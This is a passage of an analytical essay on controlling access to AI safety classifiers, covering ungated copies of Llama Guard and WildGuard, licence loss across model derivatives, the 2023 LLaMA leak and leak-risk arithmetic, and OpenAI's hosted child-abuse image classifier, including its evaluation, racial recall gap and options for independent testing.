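The figures don't show that the gate stops anyone. A refused applicant needs only one copy, and 209 downloads a month would more than cover all 20 malicious applicants in the earlier example. The figures also leave out copies on other sites and private drives. Many people who used the re-upload may have been honest, such as researchers whom Meta refused without a reason or developers in the EU whom the licence excludes. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, someone reminded the refused user that "there are models available if you look for them".

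The copy's page reproduces Meta's description of the classifier but omits the licence agreement and the words "Built with Llama", both of which Meta requires. Even if the files include the agreement and the attribution notice, omitting those words probably breaches the licence. The owner could fix this by adding a line to the page and, if necessary, two text files. Meta's licence would then allow people to download the classifier from the copy without filling in Meta's access request form.

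Other copies of Llama Guard vary in how much of the licence they keep. Hugging Face's *Llama-Guard-3-1B-INT4*, a re-upload of a compressed version, includes the licence and the use policy as separate files. A copy of the larger Llama Guard 3-8B in PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B Files*, part of the documentation for a language-processing library, also includes both files. Hugging Face's *Llama-Guard-3-8B-Q4_K_M-GGUF*, a compressed copy of Llama Guard 3-8B, has a licence label but no separate licence file. A mirror of Meta's Llama Guard 2 (2024) on another site gives the licence as "Not specified", although the description file still contains Meta's agreement.

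Meta hasn't stopped the Project llama account, whether or not it has tried. The account published another Llama model in June 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Project llama*.

### Copies of AI2's safety models

AI2 uses the same form for WildGuard and for its WildJailbreak models, which are chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Another account has re-uploaded one of the chatbots, together with AI2's *Model Card for llama2-13b-WildJailbreak*. The description file still contains the questions from AI2's form, but only as text that doesn't switch on a gate. The Apache 2.0 licence permits the re-upload.

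The same file shows that a developer can lose track of licence terms too. AI2 labels the chatbot as licensed under Apache 2.0, but made it by retraining Llama 2, which has its own list of banned uses.

WildGuard also has derived models. The Hugging Face page *rt-antigravity-wildguard-v1* describes one that a developer made by retraining WildGuard on about 25,000 examples. Two-fifths of these were unsafe examples drawn from attacks that had got past the original model. The developer merged the changes into WildGuard's weights, so anyone who downloads the result gets a complete classifier without seeing AI2's form. In July 2026 the page had no form and listed two downloads in a month.

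This is a good example of what open licences are for, since an outsider found weaknesses in a classifier and tried to repair them. The developer also states that the new model inherits WildGuard's licensing, which doesn't include the commitment to research use that people make on AI2's form.

Sometimes a model's name is the only clue to its origin. The hosting company Featherless has a page, *theblackcat102/llama-3.2-1b-instruct-allenai_wildguard_safety* (2025), for a small Llama model that someone may have trained on WildGuard's data or labels. Featherless describes it as a general instruction-following model and gives neither the training data nor a licence. Nothing on the page except the model's name connects it with AI2.

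### Training on a classifier's outputs

Meta has trained one of its own classifiers to imitate another. *Llama-Guard-3-1B* on Hugging Face includes the company's explanation. The page is another ungated copy from Project llama, and the model was downloaded 74 times in a month.

Meta cut a small Llama model down to about 1.1 billion parameters, then trained it simultaneously on labelled conversations and on the probabilities that Llama Guard 3-8B gave to each possible answer. These probabilities provide more information per example than labels alone, because they distinguish a post rated 51% likely to be unsafe from one rated 99% likely.

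On Meta's English test, the small classifier scored 0.90 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.94 for the larger one. Its false positive rate was 9%, against 4%. The gap in scores was much wider in Hindi, at 0.68 against 0.87. An imitation can therefore come close to the original in one language and fall well short in another. An outsider who saw only the labels "safe" or "unsafe" would probably need more examples than Meta used to match its results.

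### How licence terms disappear

When people modify a model, they usually keep its licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In the 320,065 cases where a model's licence could be compared with its parent's, the licence had changed 14.98% of the time. If the same share changed at every step, about 61% of models would still have the original licence after three rounds of modification.

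When developers change the licence on a derived model, they mostly choose one with fewer restrictions. They most often replace Google's Gemma licence with Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Google requires derived models to keep its restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

Licence terms disappear far more often when developers build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into 136,375 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By the paper's rules, the project broke the model's licence in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project. When the model had an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's, only 0.4% of the projects kept a licence of that kind.

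The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used. When the researchers instead applied rules from a European Commission licensing tool, they found conflicts in only 3.2% of the links. That is probably too low, because the Commission's rules are designed for ordinary software and don't cover the duties that AI licences impose. The 35.5% figure may be too high, however, because the study found projects by searching their code for a model's name and for commands that run it. Such a program may download the weights from Hugging Face each time it starts, in which case its developer hasn't redistributed anything and users may still have to pass the gate. The study is therefore better evidence that people stop seeing the terms than that developers break them.

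*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, also followed training data. It traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used the model and stated a licence had dropped StarCoder's. Restrictions on data were also lost. The image dataset wukong100m bans commercial use and derivatives, but none of the 89 models trained on it kept any such restriction.

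The study compares licence labels, not the full text of the licences. It covers popular models whose developers state their training data, which is true of only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether the other developers are more or less careful. Classifiers may also differ from models in general.

Carelessness probably explains more of this than bad intent, because people neglect even licences that ask for very little. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, which mainly require users to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. The full text was missing from 95.8% of them. Where a model had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. The missing agreement on the Llama Guard 4 copy is therefore ordinary for Hugging Face and doesn't suggest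 that the copy's owner set out to get around Meta's terms.

Better tools could solve much of the problem, but only for developers who want to comply. The 2025 study included a program that recommends compatible licences, and it found a suitable one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply, and that Meta decided case by case. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that about a week later a BitTorrent link to the whole package appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

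A developer known as shawwn described what happened next in an interview with The Verge. The BitTorrent download was going to take more than 16 hours, so shawwn looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working link to Meta's server, apparently the personal link Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model. shawwn shared it publicly, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Cutting off access was the most direct remedy available to Meta, but it delayed the spread by only ninety minutes, after which shawwn had put a full copy on a cloud service that doesn't charge for downloads.

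Meta then began requesting takedowns. A notice sent on Meta's behalf on 20 March (Meta, 2023) named one GitHub project, which held shawwn's download script. GitHub also applied the request to every copy of the project, 403 in all. On Hugging Face, osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that the site was investigating another copy at Meta's request, and asked Meta and the copy's owner to respond in public.

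These requests made some copies harder to find, but LLaMA remained available online, including on Hugging Face. In February 2025, the Hugging Face page for *llama-7b*, a re-upload of the smallest version, showed 193,615 downloads in a month. In June 2026, it showed 189,033, more than twice the figure for the official Llama Guard 4 page. The re-upload includes the licence, and its owner asks people to use it only if Meta has already approved them, but nobody appears to check. The owner of a second copy on Hugging Face, with 11,946 downloads in a month, offered to delete it if it broke any policy.

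Meta may have lost interest in removing the copies. Once Llama 2 came out in July 2023, the older model offered little that people couldn't get legally.

The leak did not deter Meta from sharing models. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that the company would continue its open research. In a letter to Meta, two US senators called the leak predictable and warned of spam, fraud and harassment (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They gave one example of someone using LLaMA to create profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. GNET (2023), which publishes research on extremism and technology, discussed the leak in an analysis of far-right chatbots. These sources are better evidence of how fast weights can spread than of how much harm the leak caused.

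A safety classifier would attract far fewer enthusiasts than LLaMA did, so a leak might happen later and get less attention. However, the files are easier to pass on. The compressed copy of Llama Guard 3-8B is a single 4.92-gigabyte file, which would take less than seven minutes to download on a 100-megabit home connection.

### The chance of at least one leak

The estimate of leaks from IBBIS's recipients used a formula that works for any restricted classifier. If each of n recipients leaks it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it private is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

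1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses an illustrative p of 0.1% a year. The last column gives the average wait for the first leak, roughly 1 ÷ (n × p) years if the number of recipients stays the same.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average wait for the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 5% | 20 years |
| 1,000 | About 63% | 1 year |
| 5,000 | Over 99% | Less than 3 months |

Choosing more careful recipients helps less than shortening the list. With 5,000 recipients, keeping the risk of a leak to 5% a year would require each recipient's yearly chance of leaking to be about 1 in 97,000, and no reviewer could identify people that reliable from an application form.

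Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that the 1,000 recipients work in 50 laboratories, and that each laboratory keeps its copies on one shared server. If the only danger is a break-in, and each server has a 0.1% chance of one, the chance of a leak falls from 63% to 5%, because there are 50 independent chances of a leak instead of 1,000. One leak can also encourage another, which increases the number of leaked copies but not the chance of a first leak.

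The formula also assumes that every recipient is equally likely to leak. If 999 people would never leak the weights and one certainly will, the average probability per person is still 0.1%, but a leak is certain. For a popular model like LLaMA, this uneven distribution may be more realistic than an equal one.

The chance of a leak can't be higher than the number of recipients times their average chance of leaking, even if the recipients don't leak independently. For 50 recipients with an average chance of 0.1%, that limit is 5%. A short list is therefore fairly safe, provided that the average chance is that low.

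Nobody has measured p. Estimating it from the LLaMA leak would require knowing the number of recipients. The senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, but the number doesn't seem to be public.

### Tracing, removing and slowing copies

A developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. It can do this by changing some of the weights by amounts too small to affect the labels. With 17 places that each have two possible values, a developer could tell 131,072 copies apart. The developer would have to repeat the mark many times for it to survive small changes to the file.

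Compression is a serious obstacle to marking weights, because it rounds the numbers and could erase a mark hidden in their last digits, even if the person who compressed the file didn't know it was there. The weights of Llama Guard 3-8B take up about 15 gigabytes in the original format and 4.92 in the compressed copy. Two recipients could also compare their copies and look for differences. A mark in how the classifier answers unusual inputs should survive rounding better, though retraining might remove it.

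Tracing identifies the recipient whose copy leaked, but someone may have stolen it from them. In the LLaMA case, shawwn thought Meta could match the personal link in the BitTorrent files to its list of approved researchers. There is no public sign that Meta penalised anyone, and a penalty wouldn't have recovered the weights. Marking copies probably works best as a deterrent, when recipients know about the marks and have jobs or future access to lose.

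Removal from large platforms reaches more people than tracing does, because most users look for models there. It works only where the developer has grounds to object, so AI2 couldn't use its licence to remove an ordinary re-upload of WildGuard. The uploader can also dispute a removal. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the site restores disputed material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner takes legal action. Developers have been reluctant to sue, and their copyright in weights is doubtful, so an uploader who files a counter notice has a reasonable chance of getting the copy back online.

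Even an inevitable leak does less damage if it happens late. If a platform replaces its classifier every year, the leak of a long-retired version poses little risk, although an attacker might still learn something from it if the new version is similar. By the table's figures, a classifier shared with 50 recipients would usually go out of use before it leaked, but one shared with 5,000 would usually leak within months.

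Expiry dates can delay a leak further by reducing the number of copies that exist at once. If 1,000 new people a year receive a classifier and each deletes it after three months, about 250 people hold a copy at any time. If p, the chance that any one copy leaks in a year, is 0.1%, the average wait for a leak would be about four years. If everyone kept their copy, the number of holders would grow by 1,000 a year and the first leak would probably come much sooner. The developer still depends on recipients to delete their copies.

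## Giving access to results but not to weights

Under hosted access, the developer runs the classifier and returns only the result, so customers have no copies to delete. OpenAI used this arrangement for a classifier of child sexual abuse images that it released on 16 November 2026, although it had published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard a year earlier. Hosting gives OpenAI far more control but requires its customers to trust it more.

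### From application to withdrawal

Customers reach a hosted classifier over the internet. With OpenAI's image classifier, the process runs roughly like this:

1. An organisation applies, and OpenAI approves or refuses it.
2. The organisation uses hash matching to catch known abuse images. OpenAI tells customers never to submit material they already know to be abusive, so this check has to come first.
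3. The organisation sends the remaining images to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI runs the classifier and sends back a reply. According to OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reply contains a list of categories, a score for each and an overall flag.
5. A reviewer at the organisation looks at the flagged images and reports any abuse to the authorities.
6. The organisation keeps a record of which user uploaded what, and OpenAI can log which customer sent each request.
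7. If the organisation misuses the service, OpenAI can close its account.

OpenAI advises customers of its general moderation service to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block. Human review matters even more when a flag could lead to a police investigation.

Logging lets the developer see what its customers do, which an access form cannot. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks customers to attach a "safety identifier" to requests that support one. The identifier is a code for a single end user, such as a scrambled version of their email address. If a user causes trouble, OpenAI can give the customer that user's code, and the customer can find the account. OpenAI says this makes it less likely that one person's misuse will disrupt access for the customer's whole organisation.

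Logs may make misuse easier to detect for this classifier than for most. A moderator and a censor send similar posts to a hate speech classifier. But abuse images are rare on ordinary sites, so nearly everything an honest platform submits should be harmless, while someone sorting an illegal collection would submit mostly abusive images. A hotline's requests would look similar to that person's, but OpenAI would know from the application that they came from a hotline.

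A developer that gives users only results can pause or end their access, which it can't do once it has sent out the weights. OpenAI already does this with its other services. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* explains that it bans developers who don't fix a persistent pattern of abuse on their apps, and that its investigators watch for banned people opening new accounts. On the day it released the classifier, OpenAI also announced warnings for ChatGPT users who try to find abuse images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

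| What the developer may want to do | Hosted access | After sending the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a customer using the classifier | Close the account | Ask the customer to delete the files |
| Limit how many items a customer checks | Set a limit on requests | Impossible |
| Correct a flaw | Update the one copy | Publish a new version and hope people install it |
| Take back results it has already given | Impossible | Impossible |

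Closing an account stops further use, but the customer keeps every label it has received and any model it has trained on those labels. A classifier's answers also reveal something about how it works, so hosting limits what outsiders can learn but does not keep the classifier completely secret.

### Who can use OpenAI's classifier

The classifier is free, but ROOST says that organisations seeking approval must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs the US clearing house for such reports. Other free tools for finding new abuse images have the same requirement. The requirement keeps out people who would have no lawful use for the results, but it could also keep out a researcher who wants to measure the classifier's mistakes and has no platform to protect.

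For a small platform, the requirement could be a bigger obstacle than the price. The platform needs a queue where reviewers can look at images, a record of each decision and a reliable connection to NCMEC. ROOST's free program Coop supplies these and an appeals process, and platforms run it on their own servers. ROOST describes Coop as the only free tool that offers both review and reporting. OpenAI made its classifier work with Coop from the first day, so a small platform can meet the technical part of the requirement without paying for software.

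The platform still has to find reviewers, train them and look after them, since the work can harm their mental health. Suppose, for illustration, that it receives a million images a day, of which 100 are abusive, and that its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would see 90 abusive images and about 1,000 harmless ones a day. At 30 seconds each, that would take about nine hours, which is more than a volunteer moderator could do.

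Coop also works with Google's Content Safety API, an older hosted classifier and one of the two that platforms mention most often. Google's service accepts videos as well as images and returns a review priority, with a higher priority meaning that abuse is more likely. A third service, which Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes, also takes both and returns confidence scores that add up to 1. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

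OpenAI's classifier handles only still images. It gives a separate signal when an abusive image may be AI-generated, and OpenAI considers it the first widely available classifier to do so. The signal could help reviewers decide what to look at first, because a photograph may show a child who is in danger now. Reviewers should not use it to dismiss images, since an AI-generated image can also depict a real child. The law is less clear about generated images. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* notes that many of the relevant statutes predate them, and asks American states to update their definitions.

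### Why the training images can't be shared

Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries, and Rodriguez and colleagues add that every viewing harms the children in them again. Developers therefore cannot share these images the way they share other sensitive data. Maastricht University can lend its escort adverts to a researcher who signs an agreement, but a private agreement cannot make it legal to hold abuse images. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier with NCMEC's help, using access-controlled data from past cases.

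Some developers avoid the problem by not using abuse images. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, contrast two methods. One trains a classifier on images that NCMEC or a similar body has confirmed as abusive. The other combines a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which requires no illegal data but misses abuse that lacks those two signs. Customers usually can't find out which method a product uses, even though the two fail in different ways.

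The law also weakens the case for publishing the weights. Much of the benefit of having a classifier's weights is being able to retrain it and measure its errors, and both require examples that most honest users can't legally hold. Those users would still gain privacy and independence from the provider. People who already collect such images illegally could test a private copy as much as they liked. Under the marginal-gain test, publication would bring a smaller benefit than usual and a risk of very serious damage. OpenAI therefore had a much better reason to withhold these weights than those of gpt-oss-safeguard.

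### What the evaluation found

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America also reports that images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to be abusive, which restates the same result. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so the share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%.

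The gain matters because reviewers' time is scarce. On the example platform, with nine hours of reviewing a day, a 48% cut would save more than four hours. Reviewers would also see fewer private pictures of innocent people.

However, the comparison doesn't show how much abuse both tools miss. If neither recognised a certain kind of image, the 48% estimate would be the same. The test images came from ChatGPT uploads, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026), so the figure may be different on a dating site or cloud storage service. It would probably also be different for a platform that now uses another company's classifier.

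Three companies that tried the classifier early reported their own results:

- At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images.
- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

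These results are encouraging but measure different things. The first is the share of correct flags among those the classifier was most confident about. The second depends on when invideo AI chooses to ban someone. The third is a recall figure for one kind of image. None measures overall recall on a live site, which is very hard to do because someone has to check images the classifier didn't flag. If one image in 10,000 is abusive, a reviewer would have to look through about a million to find 100.

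ROOST notes that OpenAI also warns customers to expect a smaller share of correct flags on a live site than in a test set, where abuse is much more common. In a test set of 10,000 images, half of them abusive, the illustrative classifier would make 4,500 correct flags and 5 wrong ones, so 99.9% of its flags would be right. On the platform where one image in 10,000 is abusive, only about 8% would be right. A platform that planned its staffing from the 99.9% figure would have far too few reviewers.

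### Lower recall for images of Black children

The most worrying result is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. Its miss rate for images tagged as showing Black children was therefore about two and a half to four times that for the other groups.

These figures require images already known to be abusive, so they are based on the case data, not the ChatGPT uploads behind the 48% estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues say that images of Black children could be more likely to go undetected in practice if the test set is representative. They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. The rough categories may affect the exact size of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of at least 23 percentage points.

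Other classifiers may have the same problem. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* reports that tools for detecting abuse images often do worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds. Classifiers trained on a British police database may have different gaps from those trained on NCMEC's data. Nobody outside the companies can compare them, because the other developers don't publish their results.

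Platforms can do little about the gap. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more images of Black children but also produce more false alarms. Lowering it only for Black children would require the platform to estimate the race of the child in every image, which would introduce other errors. Platforms can put more effort into other ways of finding abuse, such as user reports. The main remedy is for OpenAI to find the cause and retrain the classifier, since its customers have neither the weights nor the images.

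The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. A platform that submitted single video frames as images would be relying on performance that nobody has measured. Google's and Hive's services accept videos, so a video platform has good reason to consider them, but there are no comparable public figures on how well they work.

### Checking a classifier without its weights

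Outsiders know about these weaknesses only because OpenAI published a model card, a document that describes the classifier's design, training data, evaluation, intended uses and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026). ROOST calls it the first model card for any classifier of child abuse images.

OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided what to report. Some of the praise for the card also comes from people who work with the company. ROOST built the connection between Coop and the classifier, and its founding president, Camille François, co-wrote Rodriguez and colleagues' article. Still, the card includes the figure of 61.3%, which a company that wanted only good publicity would have left out. This is a reason to trust the card, but it doesn't replace having someone else repeat the tests.

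One objection to publishing such figures is that they help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply, with an argument similar to Kerckhoffs's, that a platform shouldn't rely on secrecy alone. It should have several layers of protection, and it can only design the other layers well if it knows where the first one fails. A team that knows its classifier performs poorly on certain images can send more of them to human reviewers or change the platform itself.

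This argument is convincing for overall error rates, though a custodian could still hold the specific examples that a classifier misses. The objection also does not account for a drawback of secrecy. In François and colleagues' experience, organisations routinely give up on child safety tools because they can't evaluate them or work out how to use them.

Developers have had little reason to publish results. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, with Google and the non-profit Thorn supplying most of those that platforms disclose. There are few customers, and changing supplier is expensive. A company that publishes first also invites criticism while its competitors' figures stay hidden, and OpenAI now faces questions about race that the others can avoid. Coop puts some gentle pressure on developers by including a space for a model card for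 every outside tool, even if the space stays empty.

#### Tests by independent bodies

An outsider could independently test most classifiers with just the weights, but testing this one would also require a lawful set of abuse images. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, should keep a set of verified images on a secure server. Developers would submit their models and the server would run each one on the same images, so nobody would have to send the images anywhere. The developers would get back only the results, broken down by type of content, demographic group and source.

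This plan is harder to carry out with hosted classifiers, whose developers may want to keep the weights. The testing body could not send its images through OpenAI's ordinary service, because OpenAI forbids customers to submit known abuse images. OpenAI would have to place a copy of the classifier on the testing body's server or agree a special, lawful arrangement for the test. A copy could leak, but giving it to one careful recipient is much safer than giving it to thousands.

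The testing body would also have to keep its images secret and replace some of them over time. Otherwise developers could tune their classifiers to the test, and the scores would rise without any improvement on real platforms.

ROOST's first scientific fellow, Rebecca Portnoff, is leading a study of how accurate the existing detection tools are. The study could provide the first fair comparison between classifiers, but ROOST hasn't reported results yet. It would be most credible if ROOST published the method in advance and kept OpenAI out of decisions about how to report OpenAI's own results, since the two are partners. OpenAI also calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its model card, and ROOST hopes to work with OpenAI on them.

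Independent evaluation has been done on a small scale. The British government funded five projects to build prototypes that would detect abuse on encrypted messaging services, and asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on online harm and privacy, to evaluate them. *Towards a framework for evaluating CSAM prevention and detection* describes this as the first independent, public evaluation of automated industry tools for protecting children online. The evaluation shows that developers can let academics scrutinise their tools when a funder asks. A government or large customer could ask the same of companies whose classifiers are already in use.

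### Depending on the host

A hosted classifier can change without the customer doing anything. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its general moderation service and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. An upgrade to the image classifier could also make recalibration necessary. For example, if a platform reviews every image that scores above 0.7 and an upgrade lowers some images' scores from 0.72 to 0.68, reviewers would stop seeing those images.

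Platforms can partly protect themselves by keeping a record of scores and reviewers' decisions, without keeping the images. If reviewers suddenly confirmed a smaller share of flags, that would suggest more false alarms. A rise in missed abuse is harder to notice, because nobody reviews the images that score too low to be flagged. OpenAI offers a dated version of its general moderation model alongside the "latest" one. A dated version of the image classifier would let platforms compare an upgrade with the old version before switching.

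The power to withdraw access can also hurt honest customers. If OpenAI closed a forum's account by mistake or ended the free service, the forum would lose the classifier at once, whereas a platform with its own copy of the weights could keep using it.

A second classifier would provide some insurance, and Coop makes adding one easier because it supports both OpenAI's and Google's. Using both at once could also catch more abuse. If each missed 20% of abusive images and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss 4%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because an image that is difficult for one classifier is often difficult for another. Reviewers would also have to handle false alarms from both.

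Privacy is a harder problem. If one image in 10,000 on a platform is abusive, the platform sends the provider 9,999 harmless images for every abusive one, unless it can filter some out first. Many will be family photographs or intimate pictures of adults. Hive reduces the risk by converting each file into a list of numbers, permanently deleting the original, and then classifying the numbers. A later break-in would expose much less, but the customer still has to send the picture and trust Hive to delete it.

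Safe Online also reports researchers' concern that data collected to protect children could later be used for other purposes, such as analysing private communications or limiting free speech. A contract can forbid the provider from reusing customers' images, but customers can't easily check that the provider complies. Developers who let others download their weights have a similar problem. In both cases, whoever runs the classifier can see what happens, and the other party has to rely on promises.

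The choice is most difficult for encrypted messaging services, which promise that only the sender and recipient can see a picture. Sending the picture to a hosted classifier would break that promise. A classifier on the user's own phone could check the picture without sending it to a provider, but anyone determined enough could extract the weights.
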